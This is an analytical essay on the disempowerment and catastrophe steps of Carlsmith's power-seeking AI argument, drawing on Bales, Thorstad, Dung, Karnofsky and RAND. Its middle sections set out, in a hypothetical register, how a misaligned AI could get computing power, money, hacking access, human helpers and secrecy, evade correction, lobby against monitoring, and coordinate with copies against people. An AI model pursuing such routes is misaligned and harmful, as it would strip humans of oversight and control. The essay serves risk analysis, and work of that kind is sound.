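# From high-impact AI power-seeking to permanent human disempowerment

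## The last two steps of the argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity's long-term future, either by killing everyone or by leaving people alive with no real control over what happens next. Much of the concern is about AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and gain power over people in the process. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), turned that concern into a numbered argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gives a rough probability for each.

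The first four premises lead to a world where AI systems have sought power against their designers' intentions and done enormous harm. The fifth is that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that such a loss would ruin most of what the future could have been worth. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list of claims, puts these last two under a separate heading, "existential consequences". This division is sensible because the earlier premises are about how people build AI systems and how the systems then behave, while the last two are about whether the rest of the world can stop them and how much is lost if it can't.

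### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for their three properties. An APS system has advanced capability, meaning that it beats the best humans at some tasks that give real power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. It does agentic planning, which means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, which means its model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether the system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails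 this test because it models only the game.

Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for what counts as an APS system. Some APS systems might pose little threat alone or even together, so the existence of APS systems does not establish whether they could win a contest with humanity.

With that term in place, the premises are these, each to come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
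2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and the harm is very large (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion in total, in 2021 dollars).
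5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".
6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe."

The fifth premise is the disempowerment step and the sixth is the catastrophe step.

The fourth premise depends on a narrow sense of "misaligned", which Carlsmith uses for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives rather than its mistakes. A trading program that loses money because it guessed wrong about a share price is incompetent, but its objective is the one its designers intended. A program that runs an electrical grid is misaligned if a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly as a result, but the program is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted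 when the operators tried to take the grid away from it. An AI system engages in misaligned power-seeking when problems with its objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. This power-seeking is high-impact when it does harm on the scale of the fourth premise.

Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because the harm from other failures tends to be limited. A faulty system that does not try to gain or keep power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist being switched off. He compares such a failure to a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but a capable power-seeking system might also plan to evade efforts to stop it.

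### From a trillion dollars to the loss of power

Each premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it, so the 40% that Carlsmith gives to the disempowerment step is his probability that humanity loses power permanently *given* that APS systems exist, that people have strong reasons to deploy them, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that misaligned ones have already done roughly $1 trillion of damage. A reader who finds that last condition far-fetched is disputing the fourth premise, since the fifth assumes the damage has already happened.

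Carlsmith expects people to see quite a few smaller failures before any very large one, so if the fourth premise holds, institutions did not respond adequately to those smaller failures. This makes the fifth premise more likely than it would seem if we imagined today's governments and companies facing the problem for the first time.

Carlsmith compares the $1 trillion damage threshold to three disasters, in 2021 dollars. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, roughly a sixth of the threshold, and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster cost about $770 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

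These figures give reason to doubt that the fifth premise follows easily from the fourth. Governments, armies and markets have survived a shock that cost much more than $1 trillion within recent memory. The fourth premise is also about harm, while the fifth is about power, and neither is a reliable guide to the other. Katrina destroyed a great deal without giving anyone power, and a misaligned system could gain a lot of influence while doing little visible damage, since, as Carlsmith notes, its main route to power might be peaceful, for example through the sale of useful goods and services. Getting from the fourth premise to the fifth therefore requires some account of how power, once gained, helps a system to gain more of it, and of why people fail at what Carlsmith calls correction, which means noticing the behaviour and preventing the system from getting or keeping the power it seeks.

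Three qualifications in the wording of the fifth premise affect how hard it is to satisfy.

Because of the words "in aggregate", Carlsmith's premise covers many AI systems together as well as the single dominant system that discussions of AI risk have often assumed. Many misaligned systems of similar strength could compete and bargain with one another, with none dominant, and the premise would still be true if humans had lost their power. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have almost no power relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. The $1 trillion is also a total across all the systems involved, so no single incident has to be that large.

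The tilde in "~all" means "nearly". On a natural reading, the premise would still be true if a handful of people kept some influence, but not if a large country still ran its own affairs. Extinction is one way for the premise to come true, but it doesn't require anyone to die.

"Permanently" is the most demanding of the three. If AI systems took control for thirty years and people then won it back, the fifth premise would be false, however terrible those years had been. The word also makes the premise hard to check in 2070, the date Carlsmith chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. People alive then could tell whether they had lost power, but they could only predict whether the loss would be permanent.

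### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's sixth premise borrows the concept of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith defines it more loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

The definition depends heavily on the word "realistically". If a future counted as open whenever somebody could choose it, an AI takeover would not be a catastrophe, because the AI systems could still choose to bring about a wonderful future. Carlsmith sees this problem and considers fixing it by weighting futures by how likely they are and calling any drastic fall in expected value a catastrophe. But then bad news alone could qualify. If astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the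 expected value of the future would drop, although nothing had happened to anyone. Carlsmith leaves the matter unresolved, as Ord does, and invites readers to use their own definition.

Ord also intends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that people might give rise to. This is partly why the catastrophe step does not follow from the fifth premise by definition. If the systems that took over created something of great value, humans could lose all their power without the future losing most of its worth. Carlsmith does not assume that people should keep power forever. He thinks sharing it with AI systems may turn out to be right, but he objects to systems we have lost control of forcing the choice on us.

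### Carlsmith's probabilities

The table gives the probability Carlsmith assigned to each premise in 2021, assuming the earlier premises are true, and the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
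| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He thus gave high-impact power-seeking by 2070 a probability of about 13.5%, permanent disempowerment 5.4%, and existential catastrophe 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. Nearly all the doubt in the last two steps was about the fifth premise, which he gave a 40% chance of being true if the first four are. He gave the sixth a 95% chance if the first five are true.

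Carlsmith's probability of existential catastrophe once high-impact power-seeking has occurred is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. For readers interested mainly in the last two steps, this figure is more useful than his 5.1% total, and it doesn't depend directly on his forecast of when APS systems will arrive. He encourages readers to replace that forecast with their own. If APS systems were certain by 2070 and his other numbers stayed the same, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%, but the 38% would not change.

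Carlsmith gives only brief reasons for the 40%. He thinks six Katrinas are very different from the complete disempowerment of humanity, and that the one need not lead to the other, especially if AI capabilities improve slowly enough for people to react. But he also thinks a world that has already suffered this much from misaligned systems is in a dire position, and he finds it far from certain that it would respond effectively. In his longer discussion of correction, frightening incidents could bring recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans, but the underlying technical problem could remain unsolved, and careless developers could press on regardless. These considerations don't establish 40% rather than, say, 25% or 60%, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that they do.

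Carlsmith gives even less support for the 95%. He says he hasn't thought about this premise very much, and says only that a permanent and unintended loss of human power is very likely to be catastrophic for the potential value of the future. He briefly mentions possible grounds for optimism, including that highly intelligent systems might converge on good objectives, or that the systems in charge might be conscious and live well.

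Carlsmith himself calls all of these numbers unstable. When he put low and high estimates into every premise, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Because some people worry that multiplying many premises distorts the result, he also tried a version with three. He assigned 65% to feasibility, 35% to safe systems being much harder to build, and 20% to everything from there to existential catastrophe, for a total of about 4.6%. That 20% is fairly close to the 24.7% he gets by multiplying premises four to six in the longer version. But the agreement is weak evidence against distortion, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises when he wrote the shorter list.

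### Why the total is a lower bound

The 5.1% is the probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. AI systems could also permanently disempower humanity by 2070 if one of the premises is false. Researchers might build dangerous APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Somebody might accidentally deploy a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the report in the Alignment Newsletter, likewise explains that the estimate is a lower bound because the six claims involve a fair number of assumptions, which some risky scenarios violate.

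The distinction is easy to miss. When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for comment, one reader objected that he was treating the chance of "scenarios in which (1)-(6) are true" as the whole risk from power-seeking AI.

Even with the extra percentage point or two, the estimate covers only misaligned power-seeking. It leaves out cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and cases where a misaligned system causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. The 5% is therefore not Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from AI in general.

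### His later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his total for power-seeking AI by 2070 to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so it is unclear how much of the change, if any, comes from the last two steps. If the first four premises stay at a combined 13.5%, the total can't exceed 13.5% even if the last two are certain. To reach 10% through the disempowerment step alone, its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. A rise spread over several premises seems more likely, though that is a guess.

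Carlsmith's most recent public figure is vaguer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies like Anthropic are building will destroy "the entire future of the human species." This estimate has no end date or breakdown by premise, and it isn't limited to misaligned power-seeking, so it can't be read as a further revision of the 2070 number. He also writes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, humanity's extinction or full-scale disempowerment.

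## What it means for humanity to be disempowered

Carlsmith's 40% for the disempowerment step is hard to judge without knowing what people would have to lose for the premise to come true. Carlsmith uses "power" loosely, for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing resources, factories and social influence. He suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has. This works well enough for an AI system that is gaining power, but less well for people who may be losing it, because they could have far more options than today in their private lives and almost none in deciding civilisation's future.

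### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers a more precise vocabulary for disempowerment. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. His answer depends on the kind of power.

One kind of power is power *over* someone, roughly the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Someone can have this power over you without disempowering you. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. But when the power is illegitimate, he calls it domination. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it matters whether the holder could use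 it against the interests of those subject to it.

On this definition, the ability is enough, even if nobody ever uses it. Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would dominate people in this potential sense if they ran the main military and economic systems and had no concern for human welfare. He therefore concentrates on active domination, where the systems exercise their power.

Power *to* do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Bales focuses on the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. He calls losing this capacity incapacitation.

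Finally, humanity is disenfranchised if, as a species, it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If a human dictator used AI to rule everybody else, billions of people would lose their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense because a human would still be deciding.

### Why AI can gain power without people losing it

One short argument that AI will disempower humans rests on the premise that whenever someone gains power, someone else loses it. If that premise holds, people will lose power as AI systems gain it.

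Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses. One is domination over others, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The other is the ability to do things. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, that it is useful for almost any goal, concerns this second sense. One party can gain a lot of this ability without anyone else losing any. If a researcher discovers a cure for cancer and gets rich from it, the researcher can do more than before, and so can the patients who would otherwise have died. The same would be true if the researcher were an AI system.

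Sometimes, though, the supply of a resource is limited. Suppose a region has 100 tonnes of a metal that anyone can mine cheaply, and firms run by AI systems take 90 of them. Everyone else is left with 10, even if the firms paid a fair price and never gave anyone an order. A new mining technique could make poorer deposits worth digging, and then the firms might grow richer while everyone else also had more metal. So whether people lose out depends on what the systems acquire and how they acquire it.

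AI systems can also use their power in ways that reduce people's power. A system could use its wealth to gain control over people, or could make the physical world harder for humans to live in.

### What else has to be true

Bales lists ten claims relevant to whether powerful AI would lead to human disempowerment. Four are about goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of these goals will be very broad, people won't control the goals well enough to make them safe, and the goals will give the systems reason to seek power. Three are about ability: some of these systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they will outnumber us, and we will voluntarily hand them a lot of power. The last three are about circumstances, which I discuss below.

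Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's first four premises has already granted most of the claims about goals, since those premises describe systems that plan, have flawed objectives and seek power. The premises leave open how broad the goals are, which matters a great deal. A program whose goal is to advise on one share trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilisation, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might have a use for nearly everything. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals as broad as the second program's.

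He mostly sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect as one insatiable system. This leaves a gap when his analysis is applied to the fifth premise, because Carlsmith's wording covers the combined effect of all the systems.

The claims about circumstances are less familiar. One is that active domination is most likely in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where a system can overpower people but still needs their labour or is threatened by their resistance. A weaker system can't gain power over people, while an extremely strong one may have no reason to seek it, because it can do all the work itself and people can't threaten it. Bales allows that this zone may not exist, or that AI systems might pass through it and then leave people alone.

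Another claim is that force works better than trade. But countries often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to invade them, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from AI systems still under human control. The last claim is that AI systems will acquire resources in ways that leave others with less. This could incapacitate people even if the Goldilocks zone doesn't exist, since a system can take what people need without wanting anything from them or fearing them.

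People could lose power even if some of the ten claims are false, and all ten together wouldn't guarantee it. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of the writers most worried about takeover, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who envision vastly superhuman systems with unbounded goals. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

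### The trouble with leaving "power" undefined

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this vagueness is widespread. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that few versions of the argument from power-seeking discuss the notion of power at any length. His main example is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which people often cite as formal evidence that AI systems will tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a situation *s* as:

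Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent could get from *s* onwards by acting as well as possible. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because power should concern the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over the different goals the agent might have.

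An agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve whatever it might want. The formula does not measure what happens to anyone else. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. People also differ in how much power they seek and what they would do to get it. Most want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for disempowerment therefore needs the further claim that the agent wants so much power, and cares so little about harm to others, that it would take power from everyone.

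Thorstad also says that some senses of disempowerment fall well short of existential catastrophe. He credits Bales with arguing this, which is generous, since Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be, but Bales's examples do support the claim. Bales notes that an AI system trying to prevent human interference might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. The system would have power over people, and this might amount to domination, but most lives would go on much as before.

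Disenfranchisement is the closest of Bales's three forms to what Carlsmith has in mind. Carlsmith writes that what matters is whether humans "have been left out", and he treats sharing power with misaligned systems as less than losing it entirely. But the boundary is unclear. Bales imagines humans running Earth and keeping most of its resources, but having no say in the civilisation that AI systems build across the rest of the galaxy. He doesn't settle whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad we judge the outcome to be.

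### Extinction, collapse and loss of influence

Discussions of AI risk often run together several outcomes that leave very different worlds behind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three:

- **Extinction:** no living humans remain. A disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Rebuilding need not mean restoring today's institutions or technology.
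- **Permanent disempowerment:** people permanently lose meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, along with any realistic way of getting it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous.

Economic collapse, permanent collapse and extinction each need separate evidence. If AI wrecked the world economy, survivors might still be able to rebuild, and even if they never could, they might not all die. Populations live far apart, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain what would kill the people best placed to survive.

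These outcomes can also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 3% chance and permanent loss of influence a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is 8% only if they can't happen together. If the forecaster counts extinction as one way of losing influence, as seems natural, the chance is 5%.

Collapse fits the fifth premise least well. If a conflict destroyed both the AI systems and the industrial base, and left scattered groups of people who could never rebuild, those people would have lost most of their power to do things. But nobody would have power over them, and they would still make any decisions about the future. Whether humanity had been "disempowered" would depend on which of Bales's senses of the word one used.

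### Chimpanzees and the missing ruler

Disempowerment doesn't require a single AI system in charge. Humans compete, trade and fight wars with one another, but their disagreements don't give chimpanzees a say in the outcome. Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a similarly precarious position if nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most scientific, technological and economic growth.

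The comparison also helps to separate Bales's senses. A chimpanzee in a well-protected forest can find food, raise young and live with its group without humans directing it each day. It has kept much of its power to live a chimpanzee's life, but people decide whether the forest is preserved.

The comparison with chimpanzees is much weaker as evidence that AI systems will end up in our position. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Human power also depends on culture and technology built up over generations, and a person alone and uneducated might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Most importantly, chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas people can shape many aspects of how they build AI systems.

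### One society, several verdicts

Suppose AI systems own most of the world's capital and run most of its infrastructure. People have good homes, good medicine and plenty of free time, and they vote on local matters such as schools and parks. The table applies each sense of disempowerment and each endpoint to this society.

| Sense or endpoint | Does it apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
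| Potential domination | Probably | Institutions that stop the systems from coercing people |
| Active domination | Disputed | Whether the systems direct people's lives, and for whose benefit |
| Incapacitation | No | Loss of the goods and services people live on |
| Disenfranchisement | Largely | Real human control over the large decisions |
| Extinction | No | – |
| Irreversible collapse | No | – |
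| Permanent disempowerment | Unclear | Whether people have a realistic way to regain influence |

What counts as active domination is disputed because philosophers disagree about what makes power over someone acceptable. Suppose AI systems hire people at excellent wages because they need the labour. Bales discusses one view on which this isn't domination, because the workers benefit. He favours another, on which it is domination, because power over people has to be exercised *for* their benefit and these systems are only serving their own goals.

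Whether people are disenfranchised depends on what the AI systems do with what they own. If the systems decide what to build, what to research and how to use the planet's resources, a vote on the local park gives people very little influence over civilisation. But the systems might instead be carrying out decisions that people made. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the idea that people could gradually lose influence, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase our effective control, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A society that used AI systems this way would have delegated much of its work while still choosing its direction.

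How people live at any one moment isn't enough to show whether they have been permanently disempowered. If voters could pass a law tomorrow that transferred the capital back to humans, and the systems would comply, people would still have a good deal of power. If the law existed on paper but nobody could enforce it against the systems that ran the courts, banks and power stations, the right to vote would be worth much less. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction between formal authority and effective influence, which can disappear while formal authority persists.

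A permanent loss of influence here would not be enough to make Carlsmith's fifth premise true, because the premise also requires that misaligned power-seeking caused the loss. The premise could be true if the systems acquired the capital by deceiving their owners, but it would be false if people knowingly chose to give it to them, even though daily life in the two societies might look exactly the same.

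## How an AI system could turn a small gain into large-scale power

An AI system that breaks into one company's servers gains some power but hardly reduces anyone else's. The disempowerment step requires gains like this to grow until they affect nearly everyone. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it non-trivial, especially on a large scale. He lists eleven factors that could help or hinder a system in making that move. They are only illustrations, since a real case would probably involve factors that nobody is well placed to foresee.

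The outcome also depends on the opposition the system faces. Carlsmith expects a world with APS systems to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and resisting misbehaving AI, perhaps with the help of other AI. He warns against assuming that a system that outperforms humans can do anything physically possible. For example, a system could hack better than any person and still fail against the defences in place at the time.

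### Computing power, money and hacking

Extra computing power lets an AI system run more copies of itself, run faster, or train new systems. How much it can get depends on how easily it can buy, rent, steal or manufacture hardware. An economy that relies on AI would contain a lot of hardware, but others would want it too. Making more takes time, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

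An AI system could use money to buy hardware and property and to hire people. It might get that money by investing, selling goods and services, stealing, or gaining influence over people who are already rich. Its starting position matters a lot. A system that manages an investment fund begins well ahead of one that answers customers' emails, but it also has to trade against other funds that use AI.

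Hacking could be a shortcut to both, as well as to information and to machinery that runs on networked computers. But its success would depend on how the system's skill compares with current security, and defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses.

### Machines, technology and weapons

An AI system can control an automated factory much more easily than one that needs workers, so how much it could gain this way depends partly on what people have already automated. If most power stations, factories and weapons still need people to operate them, a system gains less by controlling their computers. Carlsmith thinks general-purpose robots and fast, precise manufacturing would matter most, because whoever controls them can make many other things.

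An AI system could also gain power through advanced technology. Developing new technology can require laboratories, staff and physical experiments, and the system would have to wait for steps such as chemical reactions to finish, however fast it reasons.

An AI system could use a capacity for destruction to disempower people directly, or to make threats that get it something else. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might have some advantages in a war, since they might survive conditions that people can't and might have no known location to retaliate against, which would weaken deterrence. But people designed most of the world's infrastructure for human use, and a system that wrecked it could lose the electricity and spare parts it depends on.

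A power-seeking system might also be unwilling to use some of these means. For example, its training could have removed any tendency to harm people directly but not its tendency to hoard money.

### Human labour and social influence

Where machines can't do the work, an AI system needs people. It might pay, persuade or threaten them, or make them promises. This would give it physical labor, legal identities and access to places that computers don't control. But people can refuse, change their minds or tell others about the plan, and a plan that needs thousands of people is hard to keep secret.

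Social influence is broader than control over particular workers. Carlsmith's examples include shifting political debate, lobbying against monitoring, steering research towards technology the system could use, and backing particular politicians or companies. Sowing mistrust could also make institutions slower to respond. Such influence is less reliable than control, because a politician who won an election because of an AI system's help may still vote to regulate AI.

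### Capability, secrecy and coordination

Carlsmith's remaining three factors make all the others more effective. The first is an increase in the system's abilities. A system that outperforms any individual worker may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including its own AI. To improve, the system may need more computing power, more data, and trial and error in the real world. If its original training was extremely expensive, further training could cost even more, although better methods could reduce the cost. AI systems that improve AI could speed this up.

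Secrecy matters because people who notice a system's behaviour can try to stop it. A system might hide inside an ordinary-looking business or in places with little monitoring. Hiding gets harder as the system's operations grow, because manufacturing and research can require large, noticeable facilities. Carlsmith allows that systems might eventually operate in the open, perhaps with some human support.

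Copies of a system may share information and work together much better than groups of people do. Systems with fairly different goals might cooperate against humans, although they could be rivals.

### Where growth stalls

An AI system can use each of these resources to get more of the others. Suppose a copy of the system costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $20,000. If all the earnings go into computing power, the number of copies doubles every year, and 100 copies become about 100,000 in ten years. The extra copies can also look for better investments or for ways to run on less hardware, which would speed up the growth.

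The same arithmetic shows how easily growth can stop. If rising demand for hardware doubles the running cost, or if the copies compete for the same work and their earnings halve, each copy earns only enough to cover its own running cost. A system could escape this limit by making its own chips, but it would need a factory, suppliers, a power supply and probably a large human workforce.

An AI system's operations also become harder to hide as they grow. A few rented servers look like any other customer's, but a new industrial complex draws attention from inspectors, creditors and neighbours. Selling useful products or services avoids some of this problem, because a legitimate business doesn't need to be hidden. But the income belongs to whoever owns the system, and it adds to the system's power only if the system can decide how to spend it.

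This makes success at one stage weak evidence of success at the next, but it doesn't rule out growth to a very large scale.

### Dung's argument and the word "able"

The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument needs no list of mechanisms. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends four premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is able to disempower humanity permanently.
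2. If people can build such AI, they will, because of incentives and failures to coordinate.
3. Some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is technically hard and many actors may build powerful AI.
4. The misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a large range of goals.

Dung then reasons that if an AI system is able to disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

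This argument depends on what "able" means. If it means that the AI *could* succeed, the last step doesn't follow, because the attempt could still fail. A good basketball player is able to score from the free-throw line but sometimes misses. If "able" means that the AI *would* succeed if it tried, the last step is trivially true, but the first premise then already assumes that the AI would overcome every obstacle, from chip shortages to armies.

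Carlsmith's first premise requires only that APS systems exist, and his fifth covers whether they could disempower humanity. Dung moves that question into his first premise, where a reader might easily mistake it for a question about technical progress.

Dung supports the first premise by citing the speed of recent AI progress and the level AI has already reached. These are reasons to expect very skilled systems, but whether such systems could disempower humanity also depends on how well people can resist them, and progress in AI could strengthen that resistance too. On this point, Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers".

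Sienicki and Sienicki put the comparison in a formula:

G(*t*) = C_AI(*t*) − C_control(*t*)

C_AI is the capability of AI systems to produce serious effects at time *t*, and C_control is society's capacity to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt them. The gap between the two can grow while control remains adequate, since there may still be a comfortable margin, and it may already be dangerous even if it isn't growing. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula can't be used to determine whether a system could win, but it does show that measuring AI skill alone wouldn't be enough.

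Attempts may well succeed more often than this suggests. Carlsmith notes that a strategically sophisticated system is less likely to make an attempt that will probably fail. If its forecasts are good, it will tend to wait until it is likely to succeed. But waiting gives people time to improve their defences or replace the system, and its forecasts could be wrong.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

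Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people to gain large-scale power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a human could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the hardware used for training could then run an enormous number of copies.

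His figures draw on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how much computing power advanced AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation) and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, possibly into the billions, as the copies earn money for more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

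The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs to run. Karnofsky's figure for this is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. At her estimate, the same hardware would run about 30 million copies. He notes that using all of her central assumptions would give a higher total, though such a system would also arrive later. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to shape, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that developers now improve AI partly by letting models use more computing power when they produce an answer. If human-level work requires a lot of this, each copy will need more computing power and there will be fewer of them. Even 30 million skilled workers would be a formidable group, so the argument holds even if the number is wrong by a fairly large amount.

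Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, because he is asking only whether they could win. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The number of copies doesn't determine which side they are on. If most of them did what their users wanted, the same hardware would give humanity a vast workforce of defenders.

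They also don't show that the copies could get physical power. Millions of extra researchers can't make every experiment run faster, and they can't build a factory without workers or robots. Karnofsky responds to the objection that AI has no body by arguing that the systems could recruit people, earn money and operate robots remotely. He also expects companies to have put AI in charge of many vehicles, robots and weapons by then, because it is profitable. This makes his scenario more plausible, but it assumes that people will already have removed several of the bottlenecks.

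If people instead allowed human-level AI on only a small share of the world's hardware, Karnofsky thinks one escaped system could still be dangerous, because anyone able to rent the remaining hardware could create many more copies. He thinks unplugging the servers would make things harder for the systems but probably wouldn't stop a large population of them, because they could find human allies or hide what they were doing.

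### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied a narrower question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for one in three areas:

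- **Nuclear war.** AI would need control of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Even then, the team thought some people would probably survive, because humans live too far apart and the warheads could not contaminate all usable farmland.
- **Pandemics.** The team considered extinction plausible here, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
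- **Climate change.** Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer and colleagues conclude that human extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. They think an AI system would need four things to succeed: an objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. But they find it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

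Much of the difficulty RAND describes is specific to extinction. A system could disempower humanity without reaching remote islands or making the planet uninhabitable, and if society never collapsed, the system might not need to survive without it. RAND's findings therefore don't show that disempowerment is equally hard. Two of RAND's requirements, physical control and human help, are more relevant to disempowerment, because a system would probably need both to take power from people who resisted.

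A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that extinction becomes much easier after people have lost control, since the AI could use human labour and wouldn't need to hurry. If so, the obstacles to extinction that RAND describes mostly protect people who still have some power. The argument doesn't address how an AI system would get control.

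### What AI systems could do in 2026

Bengio and colleagues examine that earlier problem. They define loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against human control, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A system with access to cloud computing and permission to spend money has more opportunity than a customer service chatbot, even if both use the same model.

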